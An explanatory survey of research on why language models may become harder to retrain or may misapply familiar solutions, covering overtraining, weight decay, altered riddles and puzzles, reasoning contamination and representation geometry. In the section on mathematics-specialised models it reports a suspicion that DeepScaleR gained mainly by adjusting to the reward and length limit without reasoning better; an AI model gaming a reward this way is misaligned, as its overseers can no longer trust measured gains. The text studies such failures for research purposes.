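*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a larger model. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and instruction tuning is one kind of it. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining and gave each one the same instruction tuning. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning on a dataset of conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a version with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

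Springer and colleagues did not see this effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their law fits both results, since it predicts that the effect begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The agreement is encouraging, but the two experiments may not have measured the same thing. The Vietnamese test measured only how fast a model learned. Springer and colleagues also measured how much a model kept of what it already knew, and much of the damage they found was to this existing knowledge. For example, when they trained OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance with images but made it lose more of its other abilities.

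To study the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the trained parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. They call this progressive sensitivity. Early in training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more training still lowers the loss measured after noise is added. Later, the sensitivity grows faster, and more training raises that loss.

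They explain the trend with a simplified network that has two layers and learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise one more thing to disrupt, and that damage is proportional to σ. After the noise, learning the pattern has changed the loss by about

cσ − σ² = σ(c − σ)

where c depends on the width of the network and the size of the noise. Suppose c is 0.5. A pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds damage of 1, so the network gains from learning it. A pattern of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds damage of 0.15. The network is better for having learned this weaker pattern if nobody touches its parameters, and worse if somebody does.

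This supplies a reason, missing from the original argument, why anything should get worse as the loss falls. The last improvements in fit come from weak patterns, and learning them increases the model's sensitivity more than the better fit justifies. But a sensitive model is almost the opposite of a rigid one, because it changes too easily and loses old abilities in the process.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. They attribute this to lowering the learning rate, which developers usually do towards the end of pretraining. Lowering it seems to leave the model at a point where small changes to its parameters make a large difference to its output. SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained at a constant rate for most of its pretraining,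 and this sensitivity stayed flat. When the rate came down, the sensitivity rose sharply, and so did the amount the model forgot in later fine-tuning.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. In the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained for longer were still more sensitive. The final learning rate therefore cannot fully explain the differences in sensitivity, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, which could contribute.

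Developers can reduce this fragility by changing how they pretrain a model or how they introduce new data. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models of 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning when the learning rate was not reduced during pretraining. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), switching OLMo-1B to instruction data gradually instead of suddenly reduced the damage from longer pretraining, as did mixing some of the pretraining text into the new data.

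### Models that already specialise in mathematics

A model already trained heavily in one subject might resist further training in it. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters with RLVR on mathematical and logical problems. Each run used one graphics processor for less than 24 hours. To save memory, they froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones, varying the size of that set.

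With the largest set of additional parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialised mathematics model, got much worse at a standard mathematics test, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, improved. Khan and colleagues conclude that heavily specialised models are rigid, and that reinforcement learning with little compute works better on general-purpose models.

Their scores on harder competition problems support this only weakly. With one answer per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved slightly on two of the three tests and fell from 22.2% to 18.9% on the third. The two general-purpose models barely changed on any test. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning for reasoning, improved by far the most. Its score rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on one test and from 58.8% to 79.2% on another. If specialisation alone made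 a model rigid, this model should have been among the hardest to improve.

Khan and colleagues suspect that DeepScaleR mostly adjusted to the reward, and perhaps to the tight limit on answer length, without learning to reason better. They also think the models that got worse may have needed many more training steps. But a model whose accuracy collapses has changed a great deal, so the collapse looks more like the fragility Springer and colleagues found than like slow learning.

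### A worse base model that adapts better

Two models of the same size can differ in plasticity because of a single setting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter θ slightly at each step of training:

θ ← θ − ηλθ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, which developers usually set to 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks.

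The clearest case was a model with a billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter. After pretraining, its loss on new text was 2.609 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3, and 2.706 with 1.0, so stronger decay gave a slightly worse fit. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models with the worse fit did noticeably better than the model with the best fit.

So a change in training can make a model fit its data better but adapt less well. The better fit did not necessarily cause the poorer adaptation, because the weight decay affected both. In models with only 20 tokens per parameter, raising the decay above 0.1 improved both the fit and the later results, up to a point. Across all the experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss also tended to do better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measured final scores on the new tasks, so their results do not distinguish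 a model that learns faster from one that starts with more useful knowledge.

Han and colleagues suggest some reasons why stronger weight decay increased plasticity. It reduced the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new text, which means the model retained fewer details of particular examples. It also changed the geometry of the model's internal representations, so that a simple classifier could more easily read a text's topic or mood from them. Han and colleagues warn that for very large models with long training, the advantage of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh the gain in plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard decay of 0.1 throughout, so a stronger setting might shift their onset law.

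### Rewards that depend on the model's answers

Schulz kept the model and the length of its training fixed and varied only whether its rewards depended on what it did. The design comes from a 1967 experiment on pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but could not stop them. When the dogs could later escape by jumping a barrier, most of the partners failed to learn how.

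In Schulz's version, two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, played a game in which they gave two answers, each either A or B. The first copy received a reward nine times in ten for answering B and then A, and one time in ten for any other sequence. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 training updates, Schulz trained both copies on a new version of the game with different letters, separately for each of the four possible sequences.

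The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected reward. On two of the four sequences, they started behind their counterparts but overtook them within four updates. The counterparts had caught up by the sixteenth update, so the earlier training affected how fast the copies learned but not how well they eventually performed. The advantage also appeared in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

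Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the twins with unrelated rewards. The difference therefore came mostly from a benefit to the copies in control, whereas in the dogs it had come from harm to the partners. The copies in control had learned to give the rewarded answer almost every time, so much of this benefit could have come from practice. Schulz ruled this out in a further experiment by training both copies of each pair on identical prewritten answers, with the same number of rewards. The copies whose rewards depended on the answers again learned a new task faster, this time in all sixteen pairs and by almost 9 points.

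Before the new task, the copies in control had given the same answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds. They would look more rigid than their twins on most measures of variety, yet they learned new sequences faster, including two that had never been rewarded. A model can evidently behave narrowly and still learn quickly, and a test of its current answers may not predict how it will respond to more training.

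The models were small, the game was very simple, and Schulz trained only part of each network, but the result does suggest a practical risk. In reinforcement learning for real tasks, an unreliable grader gives some rewards that are unrelated to the quality of the answer. Schulz hypothesizes that such a grader would also slow the model's later learning. Developers could test this by assigning rewards at random for a growing share of the training problems and measuring how quickly the model learns its next task.

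## Whether a familiar framing overrides the problem at hand

Even when its parameters are fixed, a model can answer a familiar question instead of the one it was asked, as in the opening example of the man who wants to miss a train. Psychologists tested people for this kind of misapplied habit long before language models existed.

### The water jars

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was 100. The solution was to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, leaving 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. Several problems in a row had solutions of the same form.

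The next problems had an easier solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20, the long method still works, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while people who had skipped them usually found the short one. In another problem, the jars held 28, 76 and 3 units, and the goal was 25. The long method gives 42, and only 28 − 3 works. Many of those who had practised failed to solve it, although it was simpler than the problems they had just solved.

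Psychologists call this a mental set, or the Einstellung effect. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) notes that later studies replicated Luchins's findings and extended the idea to other kinds of problem. Practice must have caused the failure, because people without it solved the same problems easily. The usual explanation is that a method that has just worked several times comes to mind first, and the person then stops looking for another.

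The practised group had in effect fitted their series of problems better, which made them worse at a problem outside it, as the original claim predicts. But every practice problem had the same kind of solution, just as every coin in the training data was fair in the earlier example. Practice on a mix of long and short solutions would have given people a reason to check which one applied.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tried a similar test on three language models by putting worked examples in the prompt. It interprets the models' unnecessary steps as a mental set, though the examples raised accuracy without changing how many steps the models took. This is weak evidence, since a model that takes extra steps and gets more answers right has not failed as Luchins's subjects did. A closer parallel would use problems the models had practised heavily in training.

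### Riddles without a trick

Famous riddles are problems of that kind, because they appear all over the internet with their answers. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 of them and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is the next day.

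They asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the answers, and a person who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its grades. They also gave 100 adults three genuine riddles and three altered ones each, on paper and with no time limit.

The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong.

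Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised the riddles. They gave it the first 40% of each genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The second column below is the share of riddles that the model reproduced almost exactly.

| Model | Riddles recalled | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
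| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that recalled the fewest riddles did best on the altered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, beat the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 by almost 23 points.

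Models differ in many ways besides memory, so Fascendini and colleagues also compared individual riddles, adjusting for each model's overall ability and each riddle's difficulty. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's recall of a riddle multiplied its odds of answering that riddle correctly by 1.43, but multiplied its odds of answering the altered version correctly by 0.76. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a model with a 50% chance on an altered riddle would fall to about 43%.

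This is the most direct support so far for the original claim. A model that can continue a riddle word for word has almost no loss on the words it recalls, so a better fit to the riddle coincided with worse answers to a similar question. But the riddle is one short passage, and a model can have a low loss on its data as a whole while memorising very little of it, as the earlier figures on storage suggest.

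Memorising a riddle also doesn't force a model to misread the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones. Something other than memory, perhaps in its post-training, let it recognise when the trick had been removed.

Fascendini and colleagues discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle. Their human subjects were like Luchins's unpractised group, while the models were like the practised one. Someone who knew all 30 riddles might also start answering the altered versions before reading them properly. The comparison is useful for judging what a model will do, but it doesn't show that people are more flexible than models with the same amount of practice.

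One could also defend the models' answers as reasonable guesses. People rarely ask how three girls with three umbrellas stayed dry in the rain, so a reader may suspect a trick or think the writer has misremembered a riddle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whether we call the models' behavior pattern matching or rational inference, the models do not check if the question needs a trick. The researchers also accepted some alternative answers that made sense. But if most people who send a slightly wrong version of a famous riddle have misquoted it, answering the famous version would often be helpful, as long as the model mentioned the difference.

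### Familiar wording or faulty reasoning

The models might have failed on the altered riddles because they reason badly about simple questions. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this possibility with 97 well-known puzzles. One is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and the proof takes some work. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the answer an obvious yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

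Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%. OpenAI's o3 fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues then kept the easy logic but changed the story. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models in this test did better on the new stories than on the easy puzzles in their familiar wording. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, DeepSeek R1 from 67% to 73%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The models could often solve the easy problem, then, and the familiar wording got in the way. (Two of the tested models wrote the new stories, and people checked and sometimes edited them, so some may have come out clearer than the versions they replaced.)

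Counting correct answers can miss cases where a model relies on a familiar framing. o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but its solution missed that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. Instead, it adapted the difficult proof from the original puzzle, found that the usual contradiction did not arise, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. Of o1's 97 solutions to the easy puzzles, 38 contained material that belonged to the original puzzle, and 22 of those were wrong because they repeated the original solution almost exactly.

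*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) describes experiments in which seeing a wrong answer beforehand made a creative problem harder for people to solve, especially when they remembered the wrong answer strongly. Similarly, in the riddle experiment, the better a model remembered the old riddle, the worse it did on the new one.

### When longer reasoning makes things worse

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has more opportunity to notice that a problem has changed, but also more opportunity to reason its way back to the familiar version. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared models with and without long reasoning on 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. They produced the mathematics problems by asking a language model for unusual variants of competition questions, then used a second model and a human expert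 to remove variants that were invalid or had no solution, which left 84 of the 1,100 variants.

One of the puzzles resembles the classic problem where a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the new version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, read "permanently" as "temporarily", and calculated the Fibonacci sequence anyway. When another problem stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the model treated the statement as a typing error.

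Four of the models can run with long reasoning on or off. Their parameters are the same in both modes, so neither size nor training can explain the difference in accuracy. The table gives their accuracy without long reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH500 problems | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% → 30% | 47% → 31% | 68% → 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% → 21% | 54% → 23% | 65% → 38% |
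| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% → 47% | 36% → 32% | 73% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% → 46% | 50% → 48% | 66% → 66% |

Long reasoning badly harmed the two Qwen models, harmed Claude mainly on puzzles, and made little difference to Gemini. The parameters did not change, so these results concern how a model uses what it has learned. They are not evidence that a better fit makes a model rigid.

Jang and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the first fifteen paragraphs of each response took the changed condition into account. On the puzzles, 96% of Qwen3-32B's responses did so with long reasoning and 84% without it. Even so, the model gave the wrong answer much more often with long reasoning.

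To follow what happens along the way, they measured how many paragraphs of the reasoning resembled the solution to the old problem:

contamination = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ cos(rᵢ, r_old) > cos(rᵢ, r_new) ]

Here n is the number of paragraphs in the response. A separate program turns each paragraph rᵢ and the old and new solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The bracket equals 1 if the paragraph is closer to the old solution and 0 if it is closer to the new one. If 9 of a response's 20 paragraphs are closer to the old solution, the contamination is 0.45.

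Contamination hardly affected accuracy until it reached about 0.4, above which accuracy dropped sharply. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, the reasoning was more contaminated later on than at the start. A model can apparently bring up the familiar solution and then drop it, but it rarely does so once that solution takes up about half of the reasoning.

Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and told it to answer immediately. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the original ones. A developer therefore could not simply remove the later reasoning, because the model needed it to solve the original problems.

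They also tried adding hints, such as a statement that the problem contained no typing errors. The best hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems to 43%, the same as its accuracy without long reasoning. Some of the failure therefore probably came from the model treating the question as mistaken. That is sensible when a question does contain a mistake, as millions of questions in the model's training data do.

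### Later tests with reasoning switched on

Jang and colleagues tested models from early 2025. In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) removed ambiguous problems from the same set and tested three small reasoning models on the rest. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 56.5% of the mathematics problems and 73.3% of the puzzles, far more than the much larger Qwen3-32B had solved with long reasoning. The small model is newer, but part of the gain may also come from the cleaner problem set, since ambiguous questions may have made the earlier models look more rigid than they were.

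Lee and colleagues found that stopping early did not reliably fix the problem either. They stopped a model when its internal state changed abruptly and it was confident about the next token. This lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the altered mathematics problems from 48.1% to 33.1% and left Qwen3-4B-Thinking's unchanged. They conclude that a model can be very confident while following a familiar but wrong path.

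Redirecting the model worked better. Their method detects when the model's internal state suddenly reverses direction. If the new state is unlike earlier ones, the method inserts a sentence telling the model that it is shifting its reasoning and should check the new direction against the problem. If the state resembles one from an earlier reversal, the sentence warns of a loop. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose to 54.6% on the mathematics problems and from 40.0% to 44.2% on the puzzles. These gains are modest and the results vary from run to run, but the method did not change the model's parameters. At least some of the failures are therefore not closure, since the model could leave the familiar solution when prompted from outside at the right moment.

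*TuringSpace* (2026) examined the reasoning of models trying to solve interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Even when a model worked out the correct solution, it usually went back to its first, wrong belief. Models often relied on invented experience, meaning assumptions about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. This happened in 41% of attempts in the quarter with the shortest reasoning and 85% in the quarter with the longest. Length may not be the cause, because a model stuck on a hard puzzle will both reason for longer and run out of real evidence.

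The results from science problems are more encouraging. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve textbook problems about the atmosphere by writing short programs. They changed one condition in some problems so that the textbook method no longer applied, and worked out in advance the wrong answer that method would give.

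They measured how often a model failed on an altered problem when it could solve the original. Across nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, this failure rate fell from 36% for the weakest to 3% for the strongest. Turning on reasoning narrowed but did not close the performance gap between original and altered problems for every model they tested.

This is the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found for the Qwen models. The newer models may use their reasoning better, or the type of alteration may matter. A permanently infertile rabbit makes a breeding puzzle pointless, so a model has reason to suspect an error, whereas a change in the weather alters an atmospheric problem without making it odd. The science problems also needed real calculation, where long reasoning is more useful.

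Even the strongest models failed on some kinds of problem. The hardest altered problems pushed a familiar approximation outside the range where it holds, and the models together solved only 42% of them. In the clearest case, seven of the nine combinations gave exactly the wrong answer that Ran and colleagues had predicted. In a separate textbook problem about pollution on a completely overcast night, DeepSeek-V4-pro reasoned that the air must be stable because it was night. Air near the ground is usually stable at night because the ground cools, but heavy cloud prevents much of this cooling.

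Kim and colleagues reported the same kind of failure in medicine (*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, 2025). They wrote clinical questions in which a familiar pattern points towards a wrong answer, and the models of the time did worse than physicians. The models were also overconfident, which matters because a doctor may use an assistant's confidence to decide when to double-check its answers. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is better evidence that the problem can arise in medicine than of how common it is today.

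### Whether scale helps

The strongest science models were the least likely to misapply a method, but strength combines size, training and reasoning. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared seven models on whether someone who needs a car cleaned should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They have to drive because the car must be there, although the usual answer for such a short distance is to walk.

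The experiment did not let the models reason. It measured the probability of each answer as the next word and calculated

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

so that a positive score favours walking. Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8, and their scores did not change steadily with size. At a score of 2.2, a model gives walking about nine times the probability of driving. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving every time.

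Varying the distance showed how the mistake arises. When the question was about a coffee shop, every model favoured walking for short distances and driving for long ones, as expected. When it was about a car wash, distance should have made no difference, because the car has to be there. The preference for walking was weaker at every distance, but it changed with distance in almost the same way. The models gave some weight to the need to bring the car, but treated it as one consideration among several, and at 100 metres the short distance outweighed it in six of the seven.

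*BrainBench* (2026) found that models averaged 40% accuracy on brainteasers that, like the car-wash problem, have a hidden physical requirement. It argues that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. The car-wash scores only partly fit that explanation, because the models did use the knowledge but gave it too little weight.

Earlier experiments found clearer benefits from size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt but reversed the labels, so that a favourable film review was labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the words. Larger models followed the reversed labels, even though they had learned the usual meanings at least as well as the small models. Instruction tuning made models rely more on the usual meanings, so tuning a larger model could reduce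 the flexibility gained from its size.

Researchers have also looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. In one such task, a model must finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word. Larger models are more likely to write the usual ending because they have learned the saying better. On several of these tasks, however, accuracy started to rise again in even larger models.

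A fall followed by a rise would be expected if a model learns a common pattern before the exceptions. Learning a rare exception, such as the travellers who want to miss their train, saves few bits, so a model with limited capacity or training would probably learn the common reading first. At that stage, a better fit would make it more rigid. With more capacity or training, it could learn the exceptions too. This explanation is plausible for inverse scaling, but the rise could have other causes, such as a general improvement in following instructions.

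### Flexibility or wider practice

The largest recent gain is on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar environments. The test descends from puzzles that Chollet proposed in 2019. Its environments resemble small video games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every environment. When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

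That score comes from the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and works the same way for every developer's model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long session. Changing the software around the model thus raised its score by 37 points. Some of what looks like an inability to adapt may be trouble keeping track of what has already happened.

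A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become less adaptable as they improve. But models may have improved at these games either because they got better at exploring and revising their guesses, or because developers trained them on thousands of similar games, so that the test is no longer very unfamiliar. Chollet's lookup table improves in the second way. Developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to know how much each contributed.

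The same doubt applies to riddles. Malek and colleagues published their altered puzzles in 2025, so a later model could do well on altered riddles because it had learned that famous puzzles sometimes come with the difficulty removed. Fascendini and colleagues propose training models on examples like theirs and then checking whether any improvement carries over to other subjects. If training on altered riddles also made a model better at altered physics problems, that would be good evidence of a general habit of checking whether a method applies.

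Besides altering the physics of some problems, Ran and colleagues made 1,730 versions with new numbers and 2,180 with new wording. Accuracy hardly changed on either, which is some evidence that today's models have learned methods that work for any numbers and are not just repeating textbook answers. This is a useful kind of flexibility. The models were worse at judging when to stop using those methods, and textbooks may offer less practice at this, since most exercises in a chapter use the method that the chapter teaches.

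The difference between flexibility and wider practice often matters little. A model that has practised on enough questions from people who want to miss a train will answer the next one correctly. The difference matters when an assumption has never varied in the training data. Tests like those in this section are a poor guide to such cases, because someone has to notice an assumption before they can write a problem that breaks it.

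## What training does to the range of internal representations

Researchers can also look for narrowing inside a network, without writing any test questions. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the layer's representation of the input. The numbers work like coordinates, so inputs that the network treats as similar end up at nearby points. If training squeezes all the points onto a few lines or planes, the network may lose distinctions it would need for a new problem.

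### Measuring the range

To measure how widely the points spread, researchers run many inputs through the network, stack the resulting lists into a table with one row per input, and compute the table's singular values. Each singular value σ measures the spread along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, combines them into one number. As *OpticalRec* (2026) sets it out, the calculation first turns the singular values into shares of their total and then takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

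pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Suppose a representation has four directions with equal singular values. Each share is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.2. The ordinary rank, which counts the directions with any spread, is 4 in both cases.

Some researchers square the singular values before computing the shares, which gives the largest direction more weight and lowers the effective rank of the second example to about 1.003. Because papers differ on this step, their figures are often not comparable. A high effective rank is also not good in itself, since random numbers spread almost evenly in every direction and score close to the maximum.

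### Neural collapse

The best-known case of narrowing occurs in networks that classify images. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied such networks as training continued past the point where they classified every training image correctly. The loss can keep falling after that, because raising the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss on an image from 0.15 bits to 0.01.

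During this late phase, the last layer's points for all the images in a class converge until they nearly coincide at the class average. The class averages move to equal distances from their common centre, and the angles between them become equal and as wide as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The weights that the network uses to score each class line up with the class averages, and the network ends up assigning each image to the class whose average is nearest. The process is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of it appear before the network reaches perfect training accuracy.

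A fully collapsed layer gives every image in a class the same representation, so a sleeping black cat is indistinguishable from a running white one. It also places all classes at equal distances from each other, so cats are as far from dogs as they are from lorries. With ten equally common classes, the effective rank around the common centre is nine, whether the layer produces fifty numbers per image or five thousand.

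*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) reproduced the effect in a simplified model that has no images or network and lets training move each representation freely. This suggests that the collapse comes largely from the objective, which rewards the correct label "cat" whether or not the cat is asleep.

Collapse tends to accompany better results on the network's own task, even though it looks like the narrowing that the original claim predicts. Papyan and colleagues found that training through the late phase improved robustness and accuracy on new images. But a fully collapsed last layer could not help with some new tasks, such as telling sleeping cats from running ones.

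The earlier layers may still keep that information. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined layers from a network trained on the ImageNet image collection to layers from a network trained on images of places. With a small adapter in between, the combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Lenc and Vedaldi did not measure collapse, but their result fits the idea that the last layers are the most specialised.

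Language models in pretraining don't meet the conditions for full collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) treats each possible next token as a class. Two of the conditions it lists are that near-identical inputs belong to the same class and that training continues past zero error. The words "she walked to the" can be followed by "station" or "shop", so no language model can predict every next token correctly.

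### How the range changes as a language model trains

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank (the version with squared singular values) in saved copies of the OLMo and Pythia models, using the last layer's representation of the final token of the input text. For post-training, it used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from every stage.

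| Stage | Effective rank | What happened alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | Falls | The model writes repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Middle of pretraining | Rises two- to threefold | The model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short phrases in its data |
| Later pretraining | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions climbs steeply |
| Instruction tuning | Rises | The model fits its instruction data more closely |
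| Direct preference optimisation | Rises | The model learns to separate preferred from rejected responses |
| RLVR | Falls | The model earns more reward, with less variety in its solutions |

The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. So a better fit does not steadily narrow a model's representations. To track memorisation, Li and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the frequencies of the longest matching phrases in its training data. The match peaked towards the end of the rise in rank and then levelled off. Most of the improvement on factual questions came after that, so the second fall in rank also came with new ability.

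Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases of pretraining in a very simple network. The network first learned to separate the most common tokens, and its representations then spread out as it became more confident about them. When it began learning the rare tokens, it had fewer directions than tokens, so it had to reuse existing directions, mostly the dominant ones. The final phase, compression, disappeared when the researchers made all tokens equally common or gave the network enough directions for every token.

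A wider range of representations did not make models more adaptable. Li and colleagues took copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different points in pretraining and instruction-tuned them on one set of conversations. Copies with more pretraining had a higher effective rank and fitted those conversations better, but had higher loss on a different set. This resembles the fragility that Springer and colleagues found in overtrained models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no consistent link between dormant units and loss of plasticity, so it is uncertain how well internal measures of this kind predict how a model will learn.

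The evidence on post-training comes from one series of models, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. Other post-training methods could change the range of representations differently.

### Whether stronger models converge

If the task determines what a network keeps, different networks might end up keeping the same things. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, a hypothesis they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argue that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that a bias toward simple solutions rules out needlessly complicated ones.

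To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common:

overlap = (1/nk) · Σᵢ | N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i) |

Here n is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for pair i. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

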